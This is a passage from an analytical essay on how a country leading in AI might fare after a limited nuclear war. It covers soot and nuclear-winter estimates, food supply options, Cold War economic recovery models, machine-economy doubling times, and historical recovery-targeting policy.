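The Australian fires offer a rough test of how much smoke reaches the stratosphere. The National Academies committee estimated that 28 per cent of their smoke did, plus or minus 27 percentage points. That smoke needed to contain only about 2.5 per cent black carbon, the part that absorbs sunlight best, to rise as fast as it did. Some simulations of nuclear war have assumed pure black carbon, which would rise faster and stay up longer. City fires burn plastics and fuel oil as well as wood, so their smoke may be blacker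 than a forest fire's, but no one has measured it well.

Congress had asked the Academies to determine what could be established scientifically. The committee proposed four standard scenarios, of 2,000 warheads, 400, 150 and one, and urged government agencies to run several models on the same cases. It did no modelling of its own and did not estimate the effects of any particular war. It found that the fires and their smoke were the most uncertain of the physical steps. At the launch, committee members asked for less attention to extreme cases, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. Ross notes that the existing studies largely agree on the later step, that the world would cool substantially if a lot of soot got high enough.

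The United Nations is also reviewing the evidence, for the first time since 1988. In December 2024 the General Assembly created a panel of 21 experts to study the effects of nuclear war, and its report is due in 2027, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026) describes how the panel heard views from governments and campaigners in New York in April 2026. One of its deputy chairs, a doctor who survived the Nagasaki bomb, told reporters that the panel hoped to show that nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", The Japan Times reported. That claim goes further than the Rutgers team's worst case, in which more than a billion people still have food.

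### Soot from the leader's own strike

Dividing the Rutgers team's soot total for each scenario by the number of weapons used gives a rough range for the test case. The 250 weapons of 100 kilotons on Indian and Pakistani cities produce about 150,000 tonnes each. The 4,400 in the global war produce about 34,000 tonnes each, because many of them hit places with less to burn. At those rates, all 200 warheads would put seven to 30 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, and the 26 that get past the defence would put in one to four million.

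The defence therefore prevents most of the soot from the leader's own cities, but none of the soot from the leader's attack. Missile silos are mostly in open country, but naval bases, airfields and command posts are often in or near cities. If the leader opened the war with 1,000 warheads of 100 kilotons, and 100 of them set urban areas alight, those fires would add another three to 15 million tonnes of soot. The total would be about four to 19 million tonnes, four-fifths of it from the leader's own weapons. These figures are illustrative and rely on one side of the scientific dispute. If Los Alamos is right, the amount could be far lower.

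Carl Sagan, the astronomer who helped develop the idea of nuclear winter, made the same point in the 1980s about an American victory with little damage at home. Later researchers called this danger *self-assured destruction*. *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods*, a paper on screening leaves for toxins so that people could eat them in such a disaster, warns that even a fairly small, one-sided attack on cities could cause a "nuclear autumn" that starves millions.

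### Food already in store

The quickest source of food is what the country has already harvested. In *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, Richards (2025) asked how long the United States could feed itself if all its crops died overnight and foreign trade stopped. He assumed factories, power lines and railways were unharmed, so his scenario is worse for farming than most nuclear winters but much less damaging to the rest of the economy.

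American food stocks would last about 22 months starting in September, just before the main harvest, or almost 70 months starting in December. Both figures assume strict rationing at 2,100 kilocalories a day, much less waste, and no use of edible crops for animal feed or fuel.

| Source | What it could add in the United States |
|---|---|
| Stored crops, in September | about 20 months |
| Stored meat, dairy and eggs | just under 1 month |
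| Slaughtered livestock | about 1.5 months |
| A year of heavier fishing | about 1 month |
| A year of making sugar from wood | about 3 months |

The livestock could supply more than five months of food if workers could slaughter, process and store every animal in time, which Richards doubts. Converted breweries, ethanol plants and paper mills would make the sugar, using about 40 per cent of the wood the country now harvests each year.

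A country could also store more grain in advance. One person eating 2,100 kilocalories a day needs about 220 kilograms of grain a year, so 340 million people would need roughly 75 million tonnes. At $200 a tonne, a year's supply would cost $15 billion, excluding storage. Five years' supply would be about one American maize harvest. Eating only grain would eventually make people ill, but it would keep them alive while farmers and factories adapted. Stockpiling grain would cost far less than the $1 trillion for shelters, and it requires no AI.

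### Growing food in the cold

Some farming would continue in all but the worst cases. Wheat, potatoes and carrots tolerate cold better than maize or rice. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* found that New Zealand could feed its people on wheat and carrots using 38 per cent of its present cropland, even in a severe nuclear winter. But the frost-resistant crops it grows now would supply only 29 per cent of the food energy its people need, so they would go hungry if farmers lacked seed or switched crops too late.

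Seaweed can grow in tropical seas even after a large nuclear war. Researchers at the Alliance to Feed Everyone in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit organisation, modelled its growth in a nuclear winter and estimated that farms could produce the equivalent of 45 per cent of the world's food needs within about nine to 14 months. The main limit was how fast people could build the farms. Much of the crop would have to be used for animal feed and fuel, because seaweed contains too much iodine for people to live on it.

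Greenhouses keep out frost but cannot replace missing sunlight. Simple ones need little energy and would work best in the tropics, which would still be fairly warm. Modern ones with fans and filters need much more energy. Richards calculates that growing the whole American diet in them would take about 125 per cent of the country's electricity.

People can't stay healthy on calories alone. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* tested diets of low-cost foods that could still be produced in a nuclear winter and found no life-threatening deficiencies, assuming an effective response and a rapid increase in production. ALLFED's wider modelling of the worst winter, with 150 million tonnes of soot, found that adaptation could greatly reduce the famine under similar conditions if countries also kept trading food. ALLFED's hopeful results and the Rutgers team's grim ones therefore differ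 less in their assumptions about the climate than in their assumptions about how governments would behave.

### The energy cost of indoor food

An AI leader with plenty of electricity might prefer to grow crops under lamps, whatever the weather. A diet of 2,100 kilocalories a day supplies about 100 watts. Lamps lose part of their electricity as heat, plants use only a small share of the light, and people can't eat the stalks and roots. If 2 per cent of the electricity ended up as food, each person would need five kilowatts. For 340 million people that is 1.7 terawatts, about three and a half times what American power stations generate on average. Richards puts the requirement at almost seven times average American generation, which implies a conversion rate of about 1 per cent.

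Microbes do far better. Some bacteria grow on methane, the main component of natural gas, and companies already dry them and sell them as animal feed. With extra processing they are safe for people to eat, though they don't provide complete nutrition. Other bacteria grow on hydrogen and carbon dioxide. The table converts Richards' requirements for feeding the whole country into energy per person. The hydrogen row also assumes that the country makes 30 million tonnes of hydrogen a year, three times its present output, by splitting water with 50 kilowatt-hours of electricity per kilogram of hydrogen.

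| Method | Energy per person | Share that ends up as food | Share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops under lamps | 5 kilowatts | 2% | about 350% |
| Microbes fed on hydrogen | about 0.5 kilowatts | about 20% | about 35% |
| Microbes fed on natural gas | about 0.6 kilowatts of gas and 0.09 of electricity | about 14% | about 6% |

The hydrogen figure leaves out the power to run the fermentation tanks and capture carbon dioxide, so the real share of electricity would be somewhat higher. Natural gas is the easier choice for the United States, because the microbes would use only about 16 per cent of the gas it already produces. A country without gas could use hydrogen if it had enough nuclear, hydroelectric or wind power.

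Solar power would be a poor choice because the soot that killed the crops would also shade the panels. In the Rutgers team's simulations, cropland lost about 5 per cent of its sunlight in the smallest case and roughly 70 per cent in the largest. An automated economy that ran mainly on solar power could lose most of its electricity in the years when it most needed to make food.

### What AI could speed up

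Time is a bigger obstacle than energy. Feeding all Americans on gas-fed microbes would take more than 700 large plants. Richards estimates they would cost $530 billion, and that equipping them would use about half of a year's American stainless steel output. Working with engineers from Synonym Bio, a company that helps finance and develop such factories, he found that the first plant would normally take almost 50 months to build, and later ones about 42. Emergency measures might cut this to 29 months for a first plant, or 22 if the builders had learned from an earlier one. Richards considers some of the assumptions behind the faster schedules unrealistic for hundreds of plants at once. Even the fastest schedule would take about as long as the September food stocks would last.

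The slow steps in building a plant are engineering, obtaining large equipment, construction, testing, and starting up each part in turn. AI could finish the engineering before a war and adapt one design to hundreds of sites. Automated workshops could weld tanks day and night. Testing and start-up would probably speed up less, because faults in a living culture take time to appear and a contaminated tank has to be restarted. Building one full-size plant in peacetime would cut about six months from the emergency schedule, which may help more than any improvement in software.

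Automation could help farmers adapt sooner. Software could use new climate forecasts to choose crops for each field, and robots could lay irrigation pipes, build greenhouses or set up seaweed lines. But automation would not shorten the time crops need to grow. If frost killed a crop in June, farmers might have to wait a year to replant.

In the test case, food distribution might fail before food production did. Most American grain is in the middle of the country, far from most of the population. Trains and lorries need fuel, mills need electricity, and the 26 warheads or an EMP could leave a region without either. Self-driving lorries would make up for missing drivers, but they would still need diesel. Storing several months of food near where people live would partly solve this.

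### Countries outside the war

The Rutgers team's results suggest that with 4 to 19 million tonnes of soot, the United States could probably feed itself by eating much of its animal feed if its farms and transport still worked, but many other countries could not feed themselves. Without trade, roughly 250 million to a billion people elsewhere could be without food by the end of the second year, most of them in countries that had taken no part in the fighting. The 2.6 million direct deaths among the leader's own people would be a tiny fraction of the total.

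The leader could prevent much of this. In the smallest war the Rutgers team modeled, the American food surplus could feed about 370 million people 2,100 kilocalories a day, which is more than the 255 million people expected to go without food. In the war that produces 16 million tonnes of soot, there is no surplus. The leader would also need working ports and ships, and a government willing to export grain while its own citizens were on rations. Governments have banned food exports in much milder crises, including the price rises of 2007 and 2008.

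The leader could send these countries designs for microbe plants at almost no cost, but a poor country would still need steel, gas and skilled builders, and its food stocks would run out sooner than America's. Grain bought beforehand would be more dependable. At the same $200 a tonne, a year's supply for 255 million people would cost about $11 billion.

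## Estimating how fast an automated economy could rebuild

Even if survivors had food and power, the country's total loss would depend on how quickly it rebuilt. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, published a table in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) that paired possible American death tolls with his estimates of the years needed for "economic recuperation." The country had about 180 million people at the time.

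| Deaths | Years to recover |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 |
| 5 million | 2 |
| 10 million | 5 |
| 20 million | 10 |
| 40 million | 20 |
| 80 million | 50 |
| 160 million | 100 |

By this table, rebuilding would take between one and two years after the test case's 2.6 million direct deaths, and about ten years after the 20 million deaths without a defence. Kahn wanted to show that some postwar worlds would be far worse than others. He had already argued in *How Many Can Be Saved* (1959) that a nuclear war would be "a limited catastrophe".

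Kahn reached this view by dividing the United States into an "A country", the 50 to 100 largest metropolitan areas, and a "B country", the remaining towns, small cities and farmland. The A country could not survive without food and raw materials from the B country. But he thought the B country could survive alone, and had enough resources and skills to rebuild the A country in about ten years.

The usual reply is that the parts of an economy depend on one another. A small town might have an undamaged tractor factory, but its engines, loans and engineers might all have come from a city that was destroyed. The Office of Technology Assessment's 1979 study, which Atomic Archive reproduces, concluded that the surviving nation would be "far weaker" than a tally of its remaining assets and skills would suggest.

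### What the Cold War models found

Kahn's optimism rested partly on RAND's *Report on a Study of Non-Military Defense* (1958), which he directed. For that study, the economist Paul Clark assumed that 1,500 megatons had completely destroyed the 50 largest metropolitan areas, along with a third of the population and more than half of manufacturing. According to Hill's (1987) *Studies of Postdisaster Economic Recovery*, a review for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Clark estimated that output would be 56 per cent of its prewar level after a year. After ten years it would be 89 per cent if the country invested at a constant rate, or 128 per cent if survivors accepted no rise in consumption for the first five years.

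Clark's model had only nine sectors, and it assumed that each could use all its surviving capacity. Sidney Winter, another RAND economist, asked when an economy would be able to recover at all. In *Economic Viability After Thermonuclear War* (Winter, 1963), he made no predictions and considered only what the surviving resources could produce. His condition for an economy that just sustains itself is:

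**L × f(K/L) = cL + dK + R**

Here L is the number of workers, K is the stock of capital (buildings and machines), and f(K/L) is output per worker, which rises as each worker has more capital. Output has to cover the workers' basic needs (cL), the replacement of worn-out capital (dK) and fixed claims such as defence and care for the disabled (R). For a given workforce, the equation's solution K* is the smallest capital stock that can keep the country going. If less than that survives, people have to live on stored food while they rebuild. Winter described this as a race between rebuilding the capital and running out of supplies.

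Later models showed that usable capacity depends heavily on whether industries can do without some of their usual inputs. Hill describes a 1965 study by J. Wright and B. Smith, in which 82 per cent of American industrial capacity survived an attack of 6,920 megatons. When they required every industry to use inputs in peacetime proportions, usable capacity fell to zero. When they removed the inputs they thought each industry could manage without, 78 per cent of the surviving capacity became usable.

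Henry Peskin, at the Institute for Defense Analyses, got similarly unstable results in 1965. For a single attack, his model's estimates of annual output per survivor ranged from $123 to $754 in 1958 dollars, depending on whether it maximised total output or also had to meet set needs. Adding shifts at the surviving factories roughly doubled the figures. An automated economy might lack this reserve because its machines would probably already run day and night.

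*Nuclear Crash* (Sastry, Romm and Tsipis, 1987) made the most pessimistic forecast, using a different kind of model. In its simulation, first built for the Federal Emergency Management Agency, consumers, managers and officials react to shortages as they occur. An attack with 1 to 2 per cent of the Soviet arsenal could cause a collapse lasting decades. The paper contrasted this with a 1973 model in which the economy recovered within 15 years whether the attack used 4 or 20 per cent of the arsenal. A fivefold increase in the attack should have made more difference, and the paper attributed this to the older model's equations, which returned the economy to steady growth almost automatically.

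Their own model depended on guesses about how people would behave in conditions nobody has experienced, and they warned readers to trust its trends rather than its numbers. The 1979 study (text on Atomic Archive) was more cautious still, treating the speed of recovery, and even whether it would happen, as "beyond calculation". The models are better evidence about what could stop a recovery than about how long one would take.

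### Cities rebuilt with outside help

Cities have recovered well from bombing. Donald Davis and David Weinstein's *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002) compared the populations of 303 Japanese cities before and after the Second World War. American bombing had destroyed almost half the buildings in 66 of them. Within about 15 years, most of the bombed cities had regained their earlier size relative to other Japanese cities. Even Hiroshima and Nagasaki returned to their old growth trends, though Hiroshima took longer than most.

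*Economic Recovery* (Hirshleifer, 1965) had earlier concluded that history gave no reason for pessimism about eventual recovery. But Davis and Weinstein measured each city's share of the national population, so their result shows that people returned to the same places, not how fast a whole country can rebuild. Japan also had American aid worth about $2 billion, access to foreign markets, and a countryside and many smaller towns that the bombers had left alone.

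Hiroshima received outside help almost immediately. Sastry and colleagues doubted that such help would come in a modern war, because the damage would be widespread and radiation from ground bursts could keep rescuers away. Natural disasters are a poor guide for the same reason. The studies Hill reviewed generally found that an earthquake or flood had no lasting effect on a region's economy and often led to a short boom from rebuilding, but the rest of the country had supplied the money and materials.

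The comparison is more reasonable for the test case than for the attacks Kahn's critics had in mind. Twenty-six arriving warheads would hit fewer cities than the bombing of Japan did, in a much larger country. Most of the United States could still send help if its grid and transport worked. If all 200 warheads arrived, or an electromagnetic pulse shut down most of the grid, far fewer places could send help.

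Germany's experience suggests that the economic system also affects how well cities recover. Steven Brakman, Harry Garretsen and Marc Schramm applied a similar test to German cities in 2004. They found that bombed cities in West Germany tended to return to their earlier growth paths but those in East Germany did not, and they thought the different economic systems were the most likely reason.

### The regrowth formula

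If a surviving economy grows at a steady rate, the time it needs to regain its prewar size depends on only two numbers:

**years to recover = doubling time × log₂(1 / surviving share)**

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed. An economy that keeps half its capacity has to double once, and one that keeps an eighth has to double three times. The table shows the results for several doubling times, the longest of which corresponds to growth of 3 per cent a year. All the figures are illustrative.

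| Surviving share | Doubles every 3 months | Doubles every year | Doubles every 10 years | Doubles every 23 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 weeks | 8 weeks | 1.5 years | 3.6 years |
| 50% | 3 months | 1 year | 10 years | 23 years |
| 10% | 10 months | 3.3 years | 33 years | 78 years |
| 1% | 20 months | 6.6 years | 66 years | 156 years |

This arithmetic underlies the claim that an automated economy could easily recover from a 99 per cent loss. The test case is much less extreme. If the defence works as assumed and output can double in a year, an industry spread over 1,000 equal sites would lose 2.6 per cent of its output and could regrow it in two weeks. An industry with 100 sites would lose 24 per cent and need about five months. One with 20 sites would lose 75 per cent and need two years.

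The formula covers only the time after growth resumes. If a blackout stopped the factories for three months, an economy that normally doubled every three months would miss one doubling before it began to rebuild.

It also leaves out the need to feed people during the rebuilding. In Winter's equation, full automation would make output depend on machines instead of workers, but feeding the population would still take a fixed amount of output. Suppose that 1 per cent of industry survived and that keeping everyone alive took 5 per cent of prewar output. Even if all production went into new machines, industry would have to double 2.3 times before it could support the population. That would take seven months if it doubled every three months, but 28 months if it doubled once a year. In Richards's case of a total crop failure, American food stocks would last 22 months from September or almost 70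 from December, so with yearly doubling, food might run out before industry recovered enough if the crop failure began in September, but not if it began in December.

### How fast could machines multiply?

Kahn noted that the Soviet Union lost a third of its wealth in the Second World War and rebuilt in six years, according to the extracts in Wohlstetter (2010), *Herman Kahn*. This implies a doubling time of about ten years. Clark's forecasts imply doubling every seven and a half or thirteen and a half years after the first year. A robot economy that doubled every year would grow roughly ten times as fast as these economies.

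*The industrial explosion*, a Forethought note by Davidson and Hadshar, describes three stages of AI-driven industrial growth. In the first, AI would direct human workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that workers could become about twice as productive and organisations three times as effective, while the number of manual workers doubled, which would raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then replace the workers. With today's physical technology and fully automated mental work, the robots and their factories could copy themselves about once a year. In the last stage, machines building at a molecular scale could multiply much faster. They call this a rough research note and say they have less confidence than usual in its methods and conclusions.

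AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* also arrives at about a year, using a more concrete method. It uses the US government's input–output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other, to calculate how quickly production could expand if machines did all the work. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* presents the same approach with the same result, even under heavy regulation, so the two are best treated as one estimate.

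As a simplified example, suppose a factory system makes new equipment equal to its own value each year. If all its output goes into expansion, the system doubles in about eight months. If half its output goes to households, soldiers and repairs, doubling takes nearly 17 months. After an attack, the share available for expansion might be small for a long time.

Carl Shulman is more optimistic. The introduction to his 80,000 Hours interview suggests that copying the whole machine economy every few months "could be a conservative estimate", because some complex organisms reproduce in days. Organisms show that such fast copying is physically possible, but they build themselves from chemicals they find nearby, while a machine economy would also have to make equipment such as lithography machines. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Tom Davidson and William MacAskill,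 discusses a case for doubling every week, along with the limits on natural resources that might prevent it.

Many economists expect far slower growth. In a 2024 paper, Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add only about 1 per cent to American output over ten years, because he expected it to profitably take over about 5 per cent of the economy's tasks in that time. Even with this added to ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year, output would take more than 30 years to double. He was estimating the effects of the AI he then foresaw, so his result doesn't rule out rapid growth in an economy where machines can do every task, but it shows that such growth depends heavily on that condition.

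| Estimate | Doubling time | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | A few months | Machines can approach the speed at which living things copy themselves |
| Davidson and Hadshar | About 1 year | AI does all mental work, with today's physical technology |
| AI Frontiers | About 1 year | Machines do all the work |
| Acemoglu | More than 30 years | AI takes over about a twentieth of tasks in a decade |

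Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones raised a broader objection in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). Even if an economy automates most tasks, its growth is limited by the essential ones that remain hard to improve. Shulman uses this effect to explain why computers have not sped up growth. Calculation became billions of times cheaper, but other inputs did not keep up. He expects the problem to disappear once AI can replace people in every kind of work.

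The one-year figure is a reasonable assumption for an economy that has already automated everything, but no such economy exists, and the estimates are for undamaged economies. Forethought's discussion also suggests that an economy growing this fast would tend to use cheap, disposable buildings. A country that built heavy, shielded factories instead would probably grow more slowly before the war but lose less in it.

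### When one input is missing

The regrowth formula works only if every part of the economy survives in about the same proportion. That is unlikely after an attack, because some industries are so geographically concentrated. Hill describes later work at RAND by Donald Bear and Clark that grew out of *Report on a Study of Non-Military Defense*. It assumed the loss of the 80 largest American cities and found that 13 of 23 manufacturing sectors could not meet postwar demand. Demand for instruments was almost twice the supply, while textile mills had twice the capacity they needed.

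Suppose an economy needs 20 inputs of equal value, always in fixed proportions. Nineteen of them survive at 50 per cent and one, say control chips, survives at 1 per cent. The shortage of chips limits output to 1 per cent of its prewar level. The formula instead uses average survival, which is about 48 per cent, so it predicts a full recovery in only 13 months if capacity doubles every year.

The corrected calculation applies the formula to each essential input separately and uses the longest recovery time. If chipmaking doubles every year, recovery takes 6.6 years. If it doubles only every three years because chip plants are so hard to build, recovery takes 20 years. The other industries could recover after one year, but they would be idle for most of the time.

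However, if the country used its idle factories to build chip plants, and this let chipmaking double every three months, chips would catch up with the other inputs in 17 months. All the inputs would then need one more doubling at the ordinary rate, for a total of about two years and five months.

| How the scarce input recovers | Time to full output |
|---|---|
| All inputs survive evenly at 48% | 1.1 years |
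| Idle industry helps it double every 3 months until it catches up | 2.4 years |
| It doubles every year | 6.6 years |
| It doubles every 3 years | 20 years |

These figures are illustrative, but they show why how fast the hardest component multiplies may matter more than the average rate. A stockpile of chips could remove most of the problem. Enough chips for nine months at the prewar rate of use would keep half the country's factories running for 18 months, about as long as idle industry would need to catch up. This works only if the chips suit the surviving machines and the country can build chip plants from what it has left.

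Assuming fixed proportions is also too strict for many products. Engineers can redesign a machine to use older chips, much as Germany's bearing users redesigned their equipment, and repair crews can take parts from broken machines. AI could make such redesign much faster. One Cold War study reviewed by Hill found that investing $295 million in a few key industries would let the surviving economy support 200 million people instead of 151 million. A sum so small relative to the damage could help this much because it paid for the parts that limited the rest of production. A rival could exploit the same weakness by targeting those parts.

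### What does not grow back

The 2.6 million direct deaths in the test case would still count as damage however quickly output recovered. Rebuilding factories would not reunite families or cure the injured, and a government might count its economy as recovered while most of the country was still in mourning.

Trust and institutions can recover, but more slowly than machines can copy themselves. The Office of Technology Assessment expected organisation to be the most serious problem. According to its study, reproduced on Atomic Archive, people would hesitate to leave home for work if looters might come, and without a reliable currency they would have to barter. Hill points out that most recovery models assumed working money, courts and property rights.

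West Germany's recovery in 1948 shows how much currency and price reforms can affect output. In June, when the occupying powers introduced a new currency and German officials lifted many price controls, industrial output was only about half its 1936 level. By December it had reached nearly four-fifths. Some of the increase consisted of goods that firms had previously hoarded or left out of official figures, but output rose too much in six months for new factories to be the main cause.

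Robots don't need wages or safe streets, so an automated economy would avoid part of this problem. It would still need someone with recognised authority to decide whether to rebuild homes, chip plants or missile defences first. If the national government had broken up, surviving governors, generals and companies might give the machines conflicting orders. Psychological damage could matter too. In one version of the Federal Emergency Management Agency's model, recovery failed once the damage was severe enough for people's reactions to overwhelm it, though the threshold was a guess.

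A lead over other countries may be the hardest thing to recover, because countries outside the war keep growing. According to the 1979 study, in Atomic Archive's text, a large American attack would remove the Soviet Union from "a position of power and influence" for the rest of the century.

Suppose the country leading in AI loses 99 per cent of its industry in a war, while a country with one-tenth as much industry is untouched. The untouched country's industry is now ten times larger than the leader's. If both countries' industries double every year, the leader regains its prewar size after 6.6 years, but the other country is still ten times larger. If the other country's industry takes two years to double, the leader catches up with it after the same 6.6 years.

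Fast growth makes this problem worse because it helps everyone who has the technology. Even the 24 per cent loss for an industry with 100 sites would set the leader back about five months if its economy doubled every year. If its industrial lead were only six months, which is Wildeford's estimate of the American lead in AI, the strike would erase most of it.

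## How the retaliating side can aim at recovery

The recovery times given so far apply if the rival fires once and does nothing to slow the rebuilding. A rival facing a country that could replace its factories in months would probably turn to recovery targeting, which means choosing targets to delay the enemy's economic recovery after a war. In the 1970s, the United States planned to do this to the Soviet Union, and declassified documents show that its officials found it hard.

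The idea of targeting an enemy's recovery dates back to at least 1949, four years after the first atomic bombs. *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (William Burr, 2020) describes a report from that year by a panel of American officers on a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on Soviet cities. The panel expected the bombs to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, and warned that the United States would have to attack again to prevent a recovery.

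### From counting deaths to delaying recovery

By the early 1970s, officials had doubts about threatening to kill a fixed share of the Soviet population. *Secretary Brown's Response to Questions on Our Nuclear War Procedures and Doctrine*, sent to President Carter by his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, contains a 1977 Defense Department report that explains these doubts. Americans were more concentrated in cities than Soviet citizens, and American warheads were smaller. A 1972 estimate of an all-out war in which the Soviet Union struck first put deaths at 123 million Americans and 82 million Soviet citizens. Soviet civil defence might widen the gap, and Soviet leaders might tolerate more deaths than Americans assumed. The officials who reviewed the policy in 1973 also objected morally to a strategy that emphasised killing civilians.

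The *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169*, published by the Office of the Historian, proposed aiming nuclear weapons at what the enemy would need to become powerful again. The working group expected this to deter a major attack by denying the attacker any real gain from it. In January 1974 President Nixon adopted the proposal in National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM-242), which also called for limited nuclear options, small attacks meant to end a war early.

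Defense Secretary James Schlesinger turned this into instructions for planners three months later. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Policy Guidance for the Employment of Nuclear Weapons* (1974) states that the aim was to "prolong markedly" the enemy's recovery. Planners had to inflict moderate damage on facilities making up about 70 per cent of the "war-supporting economic base". They also had to assign at least one weapon to an industrial facility in each of the 250 most economically valuable Soviet urban areas.

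The 1977 report found that the first war plan drawn up under the new policy, NSDM-242, reduced expected Soviet deaths by only about 2 per cent, because the targeted factories and government offices were in populated areas.

The 70 per cent criterion was also a poor guide to how long repairs would take, because it measured how much industry an attack would damage. By the regrowth formula, an economy that lost 70 per cent of every industry would need only 1.7 doublings to recover, far fewer than one that lost nearly all of a single essential input.

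Officials knew they couldn't predict recovery well. Donald Cotter (1975), in *NSDM 242 Targeting Study*, reported that deciding how many "critical" targets to cover was largely a matter of judgement, and that the list would change as Soviet industry and American intelligence changed. Harold Brown (1978), Carter's defence secretary, cited "our limited understanding of the recovery process itself" in *Nuclear Targeting Policy Review*. The review he sent to Carter accepted that an attack would sharply reduce Soviet output, but found it unclear whether the attack would slow recovery in the long run. The reviewers also had no confidence that American targeting would delay Soviet recovery more than a Soviet attack would delay America's.

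In July 1980 President Carter signed Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59), which aimed the first response mainly at military forces, their command and the industry directly supporting them. Recovery targets were no longer a priority, according to the National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012). Planners kept attacks on general industry as an option that a president could order at once or hold back for a long time.

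Sources disagree about how much PD-59 changed American strategy. In *The Carter Transformation of Our Strategic Doctrine*, Brzezinski (1980) told Carter that it completed the third major revision of that strategy since the Second World War. The National Institute for Public Policy (2023) argues that PD-59 accepted and extended the direction set in 1974. Brzezinski wanted Carter to appreciate the achievement and perhaps take credit for it, so he had reason to stress the differences. The dispute may matter less than either side suggests, because Burr finds that the military staff who wrote the war plans worked largely without reference to presidential guidance until the mid-1980s.

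The American experience is weak evidence that recovery targeting works. The planners had thousands of warheads and years of study, and still couldn't say how long they would delay recovery. But they were trying to hold back a whole economy, and attacking one essential industry might take far fewer weapons.

### Ten missiles and an oil shortage

The Office of Technology Assessment's 1979 study examined an attack of this kind on oil refineries. Physics Today (1979) described a limited strike on economic targets as a case that nobody had studied before. The analysts chose refining because it was the best example of a part of the energy system that was critical, vulnerable to a small attack and slow to repair, according to Atomic Archive's copy of the study. They limited each side to ten missiles or bombers and assumed that each would try to do the most damage to energy production, regardless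 of civilian casualties.

| | Soviet attack on the United States | American attack on the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 10 SS-18 missiles | 7 Poseidon and 3 Minuteman III missiles |
| Refining capacity destroyed | 64% | 73% |
| Deaths from blast and fallout | about 5 million | about 1 million |

These results, which Atomic Archive reproduces, assume no special civil defence measures. The Soviet Union lost a larger share of its refining capacity than the United States but only a fifth as many people, so the death toll would have been a poor guide to the economic damage.

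Soviet and American refineries were vulnerable for different reasons. The Soviet Union had only 59, some still under construction. The United States had at least 288, but many were close together, according to Atomic Archive's text. One warhead could wreck several of them, so the larger number gave little extra protection.

An average over all factories would have understated the loss of refineries, because they were a small part of American industry but cars, tractors, trains and aircraft all needed fuel. Many industries can make up for lost plants by running the remaining ones harder, but a typical refinery could raise its output by only about 4 per cent. The attack would also have destroyed many of the ports that handled imported oil. According to Atomic Archive's version of the study, the shortage would therefore have lasted until the country built new refineries and ports.

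Even so, losing two-thirds of the fuel would not have stopped two-thirds of the economy. The government would have rationed fuel, giving priority to the armed forces, farms, railways and emergency services. The study predicted that the Soviet economy and political system would survive the corresponding attack, though with shortages and a slow recovery. Real bottlenecks reduce output less than the fixed-proportions example suggests, because people cut the least important activities first.

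### Bottlenecks in an automated economy

If automated construction could build a refinery in three months, refineries would be much less attractive targets. A rival would instead look for inputs that were still slow to replace, probably those that depended on many other industries or on equipment made in only a few places.

Recovery would depend more on electricity than it would today, because robots stop when their batteries run down, while people can clear rubble or plant crops by hand during a power cut. The leader could guard against a grid-wide failure by giving each region its own generators and fuel, though this would cost more than sharing large power stations.

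A fast-growing economy would also be hard to study from outside. If it doubled every year, about half its factories would be less than a year old, so a rival using year-old intelligence would miss about half of them. The scarce input might also change as the leader solved one shortage and ran into another. Cotter's team had the same problem with a Soviet economy that grew by a few per cent a year.

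Growth can also make an economy easier to attack. A Pentagon study of China, summarised in the Nautilus Institute's *Defense Nuclear Agency*, found that modernisation was replacing inefficient, decentralised industry with valuable central facilities that would be easier to destroy. An AI leader that built wherever production was cheapest would probably end up with similarly vulnerable facilities, unless it paid to duplicate its slowest industries.

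### Weapons held back

The refinery study assumed no further attacks, but American planners wanted to be able to threaten them. The officials who prepared NSDM-242 proposed keeping a small reserve force even after a major retaliation, so that no enemy could coerce the United States after the war. Schlesinger's guidance added that commanders should be able to hold back some attacks for a long time and still carry them out effectively.

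Suppose a rival's attack halves the supply of the leader's scarcest input, and the rival attacks again each time the supply approaches its prewar level. The table shows how many such attacks would keep the supply below that level for ten years. All figures are illustrative.

| Doubling time of the scarcest input | Delay from each attack | Attacks needed over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10 years | 1 |
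| 1 year | 1 year | 10 |
| 3 months | 3 months | 40 |

A reserve that survives for months matters more against a leader that rebuilds quickly, even though each attack delays recovery for less time. The damage wears off within months, so the rival can keep the leader down only as long as it still has weapons it can use. If the leader rebuilds slowly, the first attack is enough to keep it down, and a reserve that lasted only a few months would have few new targets.

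This is also why the leader might outlast the attacks. In the test case, about 13 per cent of warheads reach their targets. If the scarce input came from 20 equal sites, the rival would have to fire about 100 warheads to halve the supply. Ten such attacks would take 1,000 warheads, five times as many as the rival has.

Waiting also lets the rival see what the leader struggles to rebuild. Suppose the leader's economy needs five inputs, each made at 20 sites. Four can recover within weeks and the fifth takes a year to double, but the rival doesn't know which is slow. If the rival spread its 200 warheads evenly, it would destroy about 24 per cent of each input and delay full recovery by about five months. If it spread 100 evenly, watched the rebuilding and then fired the rest at the slow input, the total delay would be more than 14 months. A rival that already knew the slow input could cause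 a two-year delay by firing everything at it immediately, and would gain nothing by waiting.

The threat of another attack could slow rebuilding even before any attack came. Atomic Archive's text of the refinery study predicted that the Soviet Union would divert resources from recovery to protection, for example by putting some new refineries underground. An AI leader would also have to choose between rebuilding quickly in the open and more slowly under cover. If it spent half of its growth on protection, recovery would take roughly twice as long.

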